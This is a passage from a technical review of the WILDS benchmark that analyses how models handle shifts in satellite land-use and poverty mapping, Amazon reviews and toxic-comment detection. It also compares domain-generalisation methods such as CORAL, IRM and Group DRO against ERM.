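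The mixed model was nearly as accurate as the first model on the earlier images, with an average accuracy of 59.0% compared with 59.7%. A network of this kind can therefore handle both periods.

Koh and colleagues point out that the difference between regions is large only when time also shifts, but a difference remains even when the training set includes recent images. The mixed model's worst region was 8.8 points below its average on the later images, compared with 2.1 points on the earlier ones.

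### What changed in the African images

A shortage of African training images cannot fully explain the low accuracy in Africa. Oceania has even fewer training images, according to *Accuracy on the Line*, yet it had the highest accuracy of any region on the later images. Koh and colleagues suggest that buildings and roads in Oceania resemble those in regions with plenty of data, while Africa is more distinct and may have changed more between 2002 and 2018. They write that accuracy did not drop in Oceania, but their regional results show a loss of 10.8 points there.

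New satellites are another possible cause. WorldView-3 began supplying images in 2014, after the training period, but the team found no sharp change in performance when it arrived. Accuracy declined gradually, which suggests other causes.

Koh and colleagues think a difference in labels may be partly responsible. Africa's images include far fewer recreational facilities and many more single-unit homes than those of other regions. They found no similarly large change in labels between the periods before and after 2013. This explanation is incomplete by itself, because if the African images had always had this unusual mix, it should also have hurt accuracy before 2013, when the model scored 69.1% there.

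Part of the explanation is probably a change in the African images. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) counted these images by class and period and found many single-unit and multi-unit residential images in the later data. A change confined to Africa could easily go unnoticed in a comparison of the whole dataset, since so few of the images are African.

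Africa had plenty of housing before 2013, so the increase probably reflects which images were collected more than new construction. If so, the 32.3% partly measures a change in how the dataset was assembled. The same kind of change can happen in practice, for example when an agency that has mapped airports and stadiums starts to map villages.

Neither paper measures how much of the drop the new mix of classes explains. The first step would be simple. If π_c is the share of African images in class c and a_c is the model's accuracy on that class, overall accuracy in Africa is

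A = Σ_c π_c a_c

Averaging the class accuracies from the earlier African images, weighted by each class's share of the later ones, would give the accuracy to expect if only the mix of classes had changed. Any further drop would mean that the model was less accurate within classes, perhaps because the newly included homes look different from those in its training set. But the calculation would be unreliable for residential classes if the earlier data contain few African examples of them.

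In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) applied to the whole dataset the decomposition that Liu and colleagues later used on census data, but compared images by the features in the network's second-to-last layer instead of by raw pixels. They also separated the effect of having more images of a familiar but difficult kind from the effect of images that were rare or absent in training. For the ERM model, each of these reduced accuracy more than changes in the labels of images with similar features did. An influx of African housing would fit that pattern, since new classes bring new kinds of image, but this evidence is indirect because the analysis combines all regions.

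### Whether the older images gave any warning

Li and colleagues also asked whether a developer with only the older images could have chosen a more robust model. They compared three networks pretrained on ImageNet with one based on CLIP, a model pretrained on 400 million pairs of images and text. All four were about 60% accurate on the older images.

The team estimated each model's loss on its worst subpopulation of a given size, rather than comparing averages or fixed regions. Let Z stand for an image's known characteristics, such as its coordinates, region, year, cloud cover and class, and let μ(Z) be the model's expected loss on images with those characteristics. The measure W_α is the average of μ(Z) over the fraction α of the data where μ(Z) is highest. With α = 0.1, for example, W_α is the expected loss on the worst tenth of the data, whatever combination of regions, years and classes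 that tenth contains.

On the older images, W_α was much worse for the three ImageNet networks than for the CLIP model, and the difference grew as α became smaller. The CLIP model also did better on the later images, scoring 56% overall and 38% in Africa, while the others scored 51–53% overall and 31–33% in Africa. Choosing by average loss on the older images would have favoured one of the networks that scored 31% in Africa.

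This is encouraging, but the evidence is narrow. In the appendix's two further comparisons on the same dataset, the more robust model was again based on CLIP, so the experiments do not show that the measure can pick the best of several similar models. The measure also ranks models without predicting how far accuracy will fall, and 38% is still a poor result.

The standard DenseNet was often confident when it was wrong about images from Africa. Its average cross-entropy loss on the later African images was 5.41, compared with 3.08 for the CLIP model. A model that assigned equal probability to all 62 classes would have a loss of ln 62, or about 4.13. The DenseNet picked the right class a third of the time, far more often than guessing would, but it was so confident in its wrong answers that its loss was higher than if it had assigned equal probabilities. A mapping agency that asked people to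 check only the low-confidence predictions would have missed many of the mistakes.

### Countries within regions, and updates over time

Five world regions are a coarse way to look for failures. The 32.3% average for Africa, for example, could include countries where the model works well and others where it almost always fails. *OT on the Map* (2026), a study of how to measure shifts between places, instead uses 25 countries or smaller regions because images vary so much within a continent. It also uses only images from 2016 and 2017 so that changes over time don't affect the comparison. But it selects the 25 places with the most training images, which leaves out the places with the least data, where a developer has most reason to check for failures.

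The WILDS split also assumes that labeling stops in 2013 and that nobody updates the model for at least three years. *Wild-Time* (2022), a benchmark of seven datasets with natural shifts over time, includes an evaluation called Eval-Stream for methods that learn incrementally as data arrive. That setting better matches an agency that labels some new images every year.

The mixed-to-test result cannot replace such an evaluation, because the mixed model trained on images from the same years as the test images. An agency that updates its model in 2016 has to use it on images from 2017. Regular updates may still help, since accuracy declined gradually and each new year should differ only modestly from the last. For Africa, though, the change was large even within a few years, with worst-region accuracy falling from 48.9% on the validation images from 2013–2016 to 32.3% on the test images that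 followed.

### Estimating wealth in countries without surveys

PovertyMap-WILDS tests a shift between countries. Governments and aid organizations need to know where poor people live, but household surveys are expensive. Most African countries go at least four years between national surveys of wealth or consumption. According to Yeh and colleagues (2020), who collected the data behind this task, seven countries had never held such a survey or had gone more than a decade without one. A model trained on satellite images of surveyed countries could help fill these gaps.

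The dataset covers 19,669 locations in 23 African countries between 2009 and 2016. Each image has eight channels. Seven come from the Landsat satellite and record different bands of light, some invisible to the eye, and the eighth shows the brightness of lights at night. Each pixel covers a square 30 metres wide, compared with less than a metre in the original FMoW images. An image therefore shows an area about 6.7 kilometres wide but few details of individual houses.

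The model predicts an index of household assets. Survey teams ask people what they own, and principal component analysis combines the answers into the single score that captures the most variation between households. Assets reflect long-term wealth better than recent spending does, and the index needs no adjustment for inflation or exchange rates.

Signs of wealth can differ between countries. In Kenya and Uganda, a metal roof suggests a richer household than a thatched one, but Koh and colleagues point out that the same roof may mean something else elsewhere. Healthy crops can indicate a prosperous village, but crop health also depends on climate and what farmers grow.

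Because the dataset is small, the team split the countries into training, validation and test sets in five ways, called folds. In each fold, the model trains on about 10,000 images from 13 or 14 countries, and the OOD test uses about 4,000 images from four or five others. The scores are averages over the five folds, with one training run each. Their standard deviations therefore mostly reflect how much harder some countries are than others.

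The metric is the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual wealth, computed separately for urban and rural areas. WILDS takes the lower of the two in each fold and averages it across folds. The baseline is a ResNet-18 trained to minimize squared error.

| Training countries | Test countries | Overall | Urban | Rural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13–14 countries | the same 13–14 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
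| 13–14 countries | 4–5 new ones | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| all 23 countries | the same 4–5 as above | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The last two rows are a mixed-to-test comparison with equal numbers of training images. The official metric, a correlation, is 0.45 for new countries and 0.60 when the training set includes images from every country. This gap of 0.15 is slightly larger than the train-to-train gap of 0.12, so the test countries do not seem harder than the training countries, unlike the later African images in the land-use task.

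The gap may still overstate how poorly the model generalises to a new country. Koh and colleagues split locations at random within countries, so training and test images can overlap. Neighbouring villages also tend to be similarly wealthy, so a model trained on all 23 countries can partly rely on memorising neighbourhoods. The team accepts this because real maps become denser as surveys accumulate. Yeh and colleagues, who prevented overlap between training and test images when they tested within countries, found that performance dropped much less in new countries.

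### Why the overall correlation is so much higher

Much of the 0.78 correlation in countries outside the training data comes from distinguishing towns from countryside. Average wealth on the index was above zero in urban areas in all 23 countries and mostly below zero in rural areas. Towns are also easy to recognize from above, especially with night lights.

A simplified example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose half the locations are urban and half rural, and the two groups' average wealth differs by two within-group standard deviations. A model that predicted one value for all urban locations and another for all rural ones would have a correlation of 0.71 with actual wealth overall, but none within either group.

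Now suppose the predictions have the same averages and spread as actual wealth, and a correlation of r within each group. The overall correlation is then

(r + 1) / 2

If r falls from 0.6 to 0.5, the overall correlation falls only from 0.80 to 0.75. This is close to the pattern in the table, where the rural correlation fell by 0.11 and the urban one by 0.07 in new countries, but the overall correlation fell by only 0.04. The difference between urban and rural areas carries over to new countries, so the overall correlation understates the loss within each type of area.

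Telling which of two villages is poorer is harder than comparing a village with a city, because villages differ less from one another and the visible signs are fainter. Night lights vary little in rural areas, where most places are dark, but they still help. Removing the night-light channel lowered the correlation in new countries by 0.06 for rural areas and by 0.04 overall.

Inaccurate locations may also lower the rural scores. To protect privacy, the survey programme moves recorded urban locations by up to two kilometres and rural ones by up to ten. The image extends only about 3.4 kilometres from its centre in each direction, so some rural images may not show the village. Koh and colleagues say the true location falls inside the image most of the time, but they do not measure how much the displacement affects the correlation.

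### What the correlations mean for directing aid

Suppose an aid programme wants to reach the poorest fifth of a country's villages and picks the fifth with the lowest predicted wealth. If predicted and actual wealth follow a joint bell curve, a correlation of 0.46 means that the programme finds about 41% of the poorest villages, compared with 20% if it picked at random. Training data from the country would raise the correlation to 0.60 and the share found to about 50%, so the programme would still miss about half of the poorest villages.

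If a programme covers both towns and villages, a model that mainly recognizes towns will also direct almost all the aid to rural areas and overlook poor neighbourhoods in cities, even though its overall correlation is high. *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps* (2023) examines this risk by simulating a programme for the poorest 20% of regions in each country. It compares the share of rural regions that the programme would choose using actual wealth, satellite estimates, and actual wealth with noise added. The noisy version helps distinguish a systematic bias towards rural or urban areas from the effects of ordinary inaccuracy.

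Correlation also ignores errors that affect every location equally. If a model rates every village in a new country one unit too rich, the correlation does not change. This error does no harm when a government ranks its own villages. But a donor that divides money between countries, or helps every place below a fixed level of wealth, would give that country too little. Such a donor needs at least a small survey in the new country to check the level of the predictions as well as their order.

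## Product reviews across users, and comments that mention demographic groups

Like the satellite datasets, the two text datasets in WILDS score a model by its worst results. Amazon-WILDS uses the results for the individual users on whom the model does worst, and CivilComments-WILDS uses those for the groups of comments on which it does worst. CivilComments-WILDS is the only dataset in the benchmark that is a pure subpopulation shift.

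### Star ratings from new users

In Amazon-WILDS, the model reads the text of a product review and predicts its rating, from one to five stars. The training set has 245,502 reviews by 1,252 users. The OOD validation and test sets each have 100,050 reviews by another 1,334 users, 75 per user. Two other sets contain 75 held-out reviews from each of 626 training users.

These counts come from the appendix to the WILDS paper, and the reviews add up to the dataset's total of 539,502. The paper's main text gives 5,008 training users, which matches none of the splits. Its overview figure gives 2,586 users, but the full dataset has 3,920. The figure probably leaves out one of the two sets of new users, since 2,586 is the sum of 1,252 and 1,334.

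Koh and colleagues removed duplicates and very long reviews, then kept only users with at least 150 remaining reviews. The results therefore describe prolific reviewers, and models may be more or less accurate on reviews from a shop's occasional customers.

For the baseline, the team trained DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, with ERM to predict the exact number of stars. Its accuracy for individual test users ranged from 12% to 100%.

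| Test users | Average accuracy (%) | 10th-percentile accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 626 users from the training set | 74.7 | 57.3 | 17.4 |
| 1,334 new users | 71.9 | 53.8 | 18.1 |

The gap between the average and the 10th percentile is almost the same for both sets of users, so it mostly reflects differences between users and has little to do with whether they are new. Both the average and the 10th percentile are about three points lower for new users. Koh and colleagues assigned users to the sets at random, so harder reviews are unlikely to explain this smaller drop.

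### How much of the gap between users is chance

As with the Yelp reviews that WILDS rejected, chance alone would produce some of the gap, because each user's score rests on only 75 reviews. If every user had the same true accuracy p, the accuracy measured on n reviews would have a standard deviation of

√(p(1 − p) / n)

For p = 0.719 and n = 75, the standard deviation is 5.2 percentage points. The 10th percentile of a bell curve lies 1.28 standard deviations below the mean, which here would be about 6.6 points below the average, at 65.3%. Koh and colleagues report almost the same figure, 65.4%, for a random baseline.

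The actual gap of 18.1 points is nearly three times the 6.6 points expected from chance alone, so the model does work better for some users than for others. On a rough estimate that assumes a bell curve, chance widens the gap by only about one point, because the standard deviations of independent sources of variation add as squares. The 18.1-point gap implies a standard deviation of about 14.1 points between users' measured accuracies. Removing the chance part, which has a standard deviation of 5.2 points, leaves √(14.1² − 5.2²), or about 13.1 points. That puts the 10th percentile of true accuracy near 55%.

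Chance is a bigger problem when comparing training methods. For the user at the 10th percentile, one more correct prediction out of 75 raises the score by 1.3 points. Three runs with 40, 40 and 41 correct predictions for that user would average 53.8%, which is the ERM score. According to a 2025 comparison, the best method on the WILDS leaderboard was LISA, which trains on blends of pairs of examples. It scored 54.7%, or 41 correct predictions.

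### Reviewers with different standards

Two of the paper's sample reviews suggest why some users' ratings are hard to predict. One buyer complains that the colour of a pair of shoes fades very quickly but gives five stars. Another says that a product works well, complains only about the way it tilts, and gives four. A model can't infer from the text alone how strict each reviewer is. Some users' reviews may also reveal little about their ratings.

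Training on more reviews does not solve this. In an experiment in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, the model also trained on rated reviews by the test users, and 10th-percentile accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.4%, close to the 57.3% for familiar users in the original experiments. The extra reviews show how these people rate, but the model is still not given the reviewer's identity, so it can apply a person's standard only if the text reveals who wrote it.

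Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, work out how much a model could gain from information about the user. They compare the best possible model that sees only the review with the best one that also sees some information M about its author. Let γ be a minimum lead, in probability, of the likeliest rating over the second likeliest once M is known. Let ε be the chance that two authors' information, drawn independently for the same text, would lead to different best predictions. The error then falls by at least

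γε / 2

If the most likely rating always leads by 20 percentage points, and the best predictions differ for 30% of such pairs, the gain is at least three percentage points. The 20-point lead is a strict condition because it must hold for every review and author. Still, the result explains why training methods that ignore the author may leave much of the problem unsolved.

To test the idea, Zhu and colleagues gave a model 20 other reviews by the same user, without their star ratings, along with the review to be rated. They used a newer language model than DistilBERT because it accepts longer texts. Average accuracy rose from 72.2% to 73.4%, and 10th-percentile accuracy from 55.1% to 56.4%. The second gain is about one more correct review out of 75, and repeated runs of each method had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, so the evidence is only suggestive.

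The same approach had a far larger effect on sentences that several annotators had rated for sentiment. Adding a profile of the annotator, such as age and where they grew up, raised accuracy from 49.1% to 90.5%. Writing style is probably a much weaker guide to how generously someone awards stars. A user's earlier ratings would be more direct evidence, and a shop normally has them, but first-time reviewers have none.

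### Toxic comments and sixteen groups

CivilComments-WILDS contains 448,000 comments from Civil Comments, a commenting platform for online articles. At least ten crowdworkers rated each comment, and the majority decided whether it was toxic. The original dataset comes from Google's Conversation AI team, which also built Perspective API, a public toxicity classifier.

The domain labels record whether a comment mentions any of eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. They describe the comment's subject, not who wrote it. Koh and colleagues put all comments on an article into the same split, so training and test comments come from different discussions.

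A classifier might treat the mention of an identity as a sign of toxicity, even in harmless comments such as one in the dataset that asks what Black and LGBT people have to do with bicycle licensing. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) reports that 16.4% of training comments that mention an identity are toxic, compared with 7.9% of the rest, so a model could learn the association from the training data.

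Koh and colleagues divide the comments that mention each identity into toxic and non-toxic, which makes 16 overlapping groups, and score the model by its lowest group accuracy. Without the division by label, two identities could have the same accuracy while the model wrongly flagged harmless comments about one and missed abuse in comments about the other. The score replaces the original competition's weighted mixture of ranking measures, because such measures can mislead when a classifier has to use the same threshold for every group.

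The average accuracy of 92.2% is only slightly higher than a model would get by never flagging a comment, because about 89% of the test comments are non-toxic. Such a model would have a worst-group accuracy of zero. About 60% of the comments mention no identity and so belong to none of the 16 groups, which means mistakes on them affect the average but not the worst-group accuracy.

### Balancing the labels does most of the work

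With ERM, worst-group accuracy was 56.0%. The model mainly failed by missing toxic comments, which make up only about 11% of the training data. For example, it recognized 57.4% of the toxic comments that mention other religions. A different failure motivated the dataset, in which models flag harmless comments because they mention an identity.

Koh and colleagues then tried two remedies. The first samples each group of comments equally often during training. The second, Group DRO, concentrates training on whichever group currently has the highest loss. They tested both remedies with two groups (toxic and non-toxic) and with four, formed by also separating comments that mention Black identity from the rest. The results are averages over five runs.

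| Training | Average accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 92.2 | 56.0 |
| Equal sampling, two groups | 89.8 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, two groups | 90.2 | 69.1 |
| Equal sampling, four groups | 89.2 | 66.2 |
| Group DRO, four groups | 89.9 | 70.0 |

Sampling toxic and non-toxic comments equally gained 13.2 points without using any demographic labels in training, compared with 14.0 points for Group DRO. The 0.8-point difference is well within the variation between runs, which had standard deviations of 0.9 and 2.0 points for the two methods. The main text of the WILDS paper compares only the first and last rows, so the whole gain appears to come from Group DRO. Koh and colleagues also ran Group DRO with 512 groups, one for each combination of the toxicity label and the eight identities, and the results were similar.

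Equal sampling works largely by making the model more likely to flag a comment. Non-toxic comments outnumber toxic ones by about 7.8 to 1, so balancing multiplies the odds of toxicity by 7.8. An ideal ERM model flags a comment that is more than 50% likely to be toxic, while an ideal model trained on balanced data flags one whose likelihood, at the original proportions, is above about 11%. A developer might get much of the same effect without retraining by lowering the ERM model's threshold. The drawback is more false alarms. The drop in average accuracy from 92.2% to 89.8% means about 3,200 more mistakes on the 133,782 test comments.

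The finding holds beyond this dataset. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) found that balancing the data by class or group matched the worst-group accuracy of the best specialized methods on common benchmarks. They also found that group labels matter much more for choosing between trained models than for training them. A team moderating comments would therefore want demographic labels on its validation data, even if it trained without them.

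When Koh and colleagues trained on the product reviews with each of the five star ratings sampled equally often, 10th-percentile accuracy fell from 53.8% to 52.0% and average accuracy from 71.9% to 68.6%. A shortage of low ratings in the training data is therefore unlikely to be why the model is less accurate for some users.

### False alarms after balancing

The differences between identities are clearer once the model misses fewer toxic comments. The table shows results for Group DRO with two groups, which had nearly the same average and worst-group accuracy as equal sampling. The share of toxic comments is calculated from the group sizes in the test set.

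| Identity mentioned | Toxic share (%) | Accuracy on non-toxic comments (%) | Accuracy on toxic comments (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 32 | 72.2 | 79.6 |
| White | 28 | 73.4 | 78.8 |
| LGBTQ | 27 | 76.0 | 73.7 |
| Muslim | 23 | 80.7 | 72.1 |
| Male | 15 | 88.4 | 75.1 |
| Other religions | 15 | 87.4 | 72.0 |
| Female | 14 | 90.0 | 73.7 |
| Christian | 9 | 92.6 | 69.2 |

The model wrongly flags 27.8% of the harmless comments that mention Black people but only 7.4% of those that mention Christians. The official score does not reflect this difference because it is the lowest accuracy in the table, which is for toxic comments that mention Christians.

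False alarms rise almost exactly in line with the share of toxic comments. We would expect this if the model treated certain identities as evidence of toxicity. But some subjects may instead be harder to judge, and Koh and colleagues acknowledge that even an unbiased model could then make more mistakes on them. Changing only the identity in otherwise identical sentences would help separate the two explanations.

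Separating comments about Black people in training improved accuracy on those comments only slightly, and accuracy fell for some other groups, including harmless comments that mention LGBTQ people.

Koh and colleagues cite a finding by Jones and colleagues (2021) that letting a model abstain when it is unsure can make its results on minority groups even worse. A moderation team that plans to send only the uncertain comments to human moderators would first have to check how often the model makes high-confidence errors on comments that mention each identity.

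The benchmark is also simpler than real comment moderation. Most of the comments were written within about a year, so it does not test changes in slang or in the subjects people argue about. Combining Jewish, Hindu, Buddhist and atheist identities into "other religions" makes the group large enough to measure, but could hide poor results for one of them.

### Later results

Worst-group accuracy on CivilComments-WILDS has improved little since 2021. *UNMASK* (2026), a study of shortcuts in text classifiers, tested BERT and RoBERTa, two larger relatives of DistilBERT. With ERM, they scored 59.0% and 55.7%. The best method reached about 72% with both models, roughly two points above the 2021 Group DRO result. It retrained only the final layer, using data balanced across groups defined by text features that the study had identified as likely shortcuts.

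More labeled comments did not help much either. In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, a model trained with equal sampling scored 66.6%, and adding about 1.5 million labeled comments raised the score to 69.4%. The original paper's score for equal sampling was 2.6 points higher than that 66.6%, with the same type of model, so small differences between papers should carry little weight.

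Different models can also fail in opposite ways. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) reports a model that did worst on harmless comments that mention Black people, classifying 44.0% of them correctly and flagging the rest as toxic. The ERM model of 2021 mostly erred by missing toxic comments. Anyone choosing a model for moderation needs the accuracy for all 16 groups, since the lowest figure alone does not show which kind of mistake the model makes.

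Large language models can classify comments from instructions, without training on this dataset. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, on harmless comments from Civil Comments. Roughly half of its false alarms were on comments with no offensive terms, so such terms alone do not explain its errors. This split is approximate because a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, was used to identify which comments contained offensive terms. The study measured false alarms on a sample of comments, so it does not give a worst-group accuracy to compare with the 72%.

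*Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) uses older results for 56 language models, most of them from 2022 and 2023. Each model judged 2,000 comments, half mentioning Black people and half mentioning White people, and 29.4% of the comments were toxic. The study measures fairness by how much the share of comments a model flags as toxic differs between the two halves. Cohere's medium model had a difference of only 1.0 percentage point, but its accuracy was 29.7%, almost the same as it would get by flagging every comment. AI21's J1-Large had a difference of 2.5 points and an accuracy of 67.8%, still below the 70.6% it would get by flagging none.

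## Training against the shift with domain labels

ERM ignores the domain labels that come with every WILDS training example. Many proposed training methods use these labels to make a model depend less on features specific to individual domains. Koh and colleagues tested three well-known ones, CORAL, IRM and Group DRO. On the datasets with unseen domains, none of the three clearly improved on ERM.

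### What the three methods optimize

A classification network turns each input into a list of numbers, called features, and its last layer predicts the label from them. CORAL and IRM add a penalty to ERM's average loss when the features behave differently across domains. The penalty weight, λ, sets how much the penalty counts relative to predicting the training labels correctly.

CORAL, which Sun and Saenko introduced in 2016, compares the means and covariances of the features. If μ_i is the average feature vector in domain i and C_i is the covariance matrix, the network minimizes

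average loss + λ × average over pairs of domains of (‖μ_i − μ_j‖² + ‖C_i − C_j‖²)

If one hospital's slides are pinker than another's, a feature that measures pinkness has a different mean at each hospital, and the network can reduce the penalty by dropping that feature. Because the penalty also compares covariances, it applies to features that have the same means everywhere but vary together at only one hospital. If the features have similar distributions at all the training hospitals, a classifier that uses them may also work at a new one.

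IRM (invariant risk minimization), from Arjovsky and colleagues in 2019, looks for features for which a single classifier is optimal in every training domain. A feature can be more common in one domain than in another, but it must have the same relationship to the label in both. If a fallen log appears with peccaries at one camera and with ocelots at another, the best classifier for the first camera treats the log as evidence of a peccary and the best one for the second does not, so IRM penalizes using the log. The network can still use the shape of a peccary's snout, which indicates a peccary at both cameras.

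Finding the best classifier for every domain at every training step would be very slow. The practical version of IRM checks only whether scaling the classifier's outputs up or down would reduce a domain's loss. If L_d(s) is the loss in domain d when the outputs are multiplied by s, the network minimizes

average loss + λ × average over domains of (slope of L_d at s = 1)²

A slope of zero means that no small rescaling would help, so the classifier is already optimal for that domain in this limited sense.

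Group DRO (distributionally robust optimization) has no such penalty. It replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst domain:

minimize over models: max_d L_d

The algorithm gives each domain a weight and raises the weights of domains with high losses, so the model learns more from their examples. This suits a subpopulation shift, where performance on the worst training group limits how badly the model can do at test time. For unseen domains, one can only hope that a model with similar results at all its training hospitals depends less on what is particular to any one of them.

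### The tests and their results

Koh and colleagues trained each method with the same network and basic settings as ERM. They tried penalty weights of 0.1, 1 and 10 for CORAL and of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 for IRM, and kept the weight that did best on the OOD validation set. For group DRO, they used the default step size. They ran each method as many times as the ERM baseline on the same dataset. The domains were cameras, hospitals, years, countries and users.

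The table shows results on the OOD test sets, with standard deviations in parentheses.

| Dataset | Metric | ERM | Group DRO | IRM | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | macro F1 | 31.0 (1.3) | 23.9 (2.1) | 15.1 (4.9) | 32.8 (0.1) |
| Camelyon17 | average accuracy | 70.3 (6.4) | 68.4 (7.3) | 64.2 (8.1) | 59.5 (7.7) |
| FMoW | worst-region accuracy | 32.3 (1.3) | 30.8 (0.8) | 30.0 (1.4) | 31.7 (1.2) |
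| PovertyMap | lower of urban and rural correlations | 0.45 (0.06) | 0.39 (0.06) | 0.43 (0.07) | 0.44 (0.06) |
| Amazon | 10th-percentile accuracy | 53.8 (0.8) | 53.3 (0.0) | 52.4 (0.8) | 52.9 (0.8) |

Only one of the 15 results for the new methods is higher than ERM's. CORAL scored 32.8 on the camera-trap photographs, compared with 31.0 for ERM. But CORAL scored slightly lower than ERM (37.0 against 37.4) on the 32 validation cameras, which were also absent from the training set. It also scored lower on cameras that were in the training set (43.5 against 47.0). CORAL's ID-OOD gap was 5.3 points smaller than ERM's, but 3.5 of those points came from its lower ID score.

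On the tumour slides from the test hospital, CORAL's accuracy was 10.8 points lower than ERM's. With ten runs of each method, a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. At the validation hospital, however, CORAL and IRM both scored 86.2%, slightly above ERM's 84.9%, so a developer choosing by validation accuracy would have rejected ERM, which had the highest accuracy at the test hospital.

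The methods did no better on the other datasets with unseen domains. On the cell images, for example, IRM's accuracy was 8.2%, compared with 29.9% for ERM. Group DRO did help on the online comments, the only pure subpopulation shift in WILDS, but balancing the labels worked nearly as well.

Tuning selected the weakest available penalty for both CORAL and IRM on Camelyon17, FMoW and PovertyMap, and for IRM on Amazon. The options did not include a weight of zero, so a weaker penalty, or none, might have done better.

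Even with a tiny penalty, these methods differ from ERM because they sample every domain equally often. The number of photographs per camera in iWildCam ranges from 1 to 8,494, so a camera with a handful of pictures can have as much influence as one with thousands. Koh and colleagues do not report ERM with this sampling for the five datasets in the table, so some of the losses could come from the sampling rather than the penalties.

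The choice of domains also matters for the satellite images. Group DRO treated each year as a domain, so it gave the most weight to the hardest year, but the metric is accuracy in the worst region. Using regions as domains would probably not have improved accuracy in Africa. On images from the training period, ERM was more accurate there than in most regions, so Group DRO would likely have given African images little extra weight.

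### Why the methods did not help

Koh and colleagues point out that two of the three methods come from work on other problems. CORAL originally matched labeled training data to unlabeled data from the domain where the model would be used. Without that unlabeled data, it can only match the training domains to one another, and features matched across three hospitals may still differ at a fourth. Group DRO was designed for groups that are present in training.

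CORAL and IRM are also harder to use on the WILDS datasets that have many small domains. They need several examples from a domain at once to estimate how its features behave, but a training step uses only a small batch. By default, each batch contained eight examples from each of a few domains, so a batch of 16 camera-trap photographs covered two of the 243 training cameras. The network for this task has 2,048 features, so CORAL would have to use eight photographs to estimate a camera's covariance matrix, which has about two million distinct entries. Two sets of eight photographs from the same camera could easily give very different matrices, and much of the penalty would then be noise.

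Koh and colleagues suspect that IRM scored very low on the camera traps because its penalty estimate is biased downward when the code samples small domains without replacement, but they did not test this. The standard code estimates the squared average slope for a domain by multiplying slopes from two separate halves of a batch. Suppose a camera has only two photographs, with slopes of +1 and −1. The average slope is zero, so the penalty should be zero, but the two halves always give (+1) × (−1) = −1. Training could then reduce the total loss by pushing the two slopes further apart.

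A more basic objection is that a feature can differ between domains and still be useful. If 40% of the photographs at a Kenyan camera show elephants and none at a Guatemalan camera do, any feature that recognizes elephants has a different mean at the two cameras. CORAL penalizes that feature even though the classifier needs it. IRM avoids this problem because the feature indicates an elephant wherever it occurs.

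*Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (Gao, Sagawa and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar point about backgrounds. The number of trees in front of a camera has no general connection with the species it photographs, but an elephant is more likely in a dry savanna and almost impossible in a Guatemalan forest. When an animal is blurred or half hidden, the habitat may be the best clue. In the tumour data, hospitals differ both in staining and in how advanced their patients' cancers are. Most patients at two of the training hospitals have the earlier stage, pN1, while nearly half of those at the third have the later stage, pN2. Stage affects how a tumour looks under the microscope, so a network that removes every difference between hospitals may lose information about the tumours.

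Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026) prove a formal version of this objection in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*. They use the mutual information I(Z;Y) to measure how much information the features Z carry about the label Y, and they require that, among examples with the same label, the features carry no information about the domain. Each added domain adds conditions the features must satisfy, so the largest achievable I(Z;Y) can only stay the same or fall.

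The theorem leaves out the main benefit of adding domains, which is that they help expose misleading cues. In an experiment with a fixed training budget, Nguyen and colleagues found that accuracy in a new domain first rose as they added training domains and then fell. Invariance may therefore help in small amounts but do harm in large ones. This could be one reason tuning selected weak penalties in WILDS, although noisy penalties would have the same effect.

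### Which validation set should choose the model

Koh and colleagues used the OOD validation set to choose penalty weights and decide when to stop training for all the WILDS baselines. For ERM, they compared this with selection on held-out data from the training domains, using six datasets.

| Dataset | OOD score, chosen on ID validation data | OOD score, chosen on OOD validation data |
|---|---|---|
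| iWildCam | 29.8 | 31.0 |
| Camelyon17 | 65.8 | 70.3 |
| FMoW | 31.9 | 32.8 |
| PovertyMap | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Amazon | 53.8 | 53.8 |
| Py150 | 67.9 | 67.9 |

(The last column differs slightly from the main results for FMoW and PovertyMap.) The OOD validation set gave equal or better results on every dataset, but the gains were mostly small. The largest was on Camelyon17, where using OOD instead of ID selection raised accuracy at the new hospital by 4.5 points but lowered it at the training hospitals from 98.7% to 93.2%. That is worthwhile for a company selling to new hospitals, but not for a hospital that supplied the training data and wants to use the model itself.

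Earlier work had found the opposite. Koh and colleagues report that on DomainBed, selecting models on ID data led to better OOD performance than selecting them on a held-out domain. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced this testbed, which has seven datasets, nine baseline methods and three ways of selecting a model.

The datasets probably explain much of the disagreement. DomainBed's datasets tend to have only a few domains, which can be as different as cartoons and photographs. Setting one aside for validation leaves noticeably less variety for training, and a model's score on cartoons may not predict its score on photographs well. In iWildCam, the 32 randomly chosen validation cameras are a fair sample of the cameras the model will be used on, and 243 remain for training. The selection procedures also differed, and Koh and colleagues call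 for further study. A developer with many similar domains has good reason to hold some out, while one with a few very different domains could reasonably try both approaches.

Results for the training methods are similar on the two benchmarks. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that a carefully implemented ERM matched the best methods on all their datasets. They attribute much of the confusion in the field to inconsistent comparisons between papers, which used different datasets, networks and selection rules. They also argue that a training method is incomplete until its developers specify how to choose its settings without looking at the test domain. CORAL's result on Camelyon17 shows how much the selection rule matters, because its settings were chosen using a hospital where it looked better than ERM.

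### Matching gradients and blending examples

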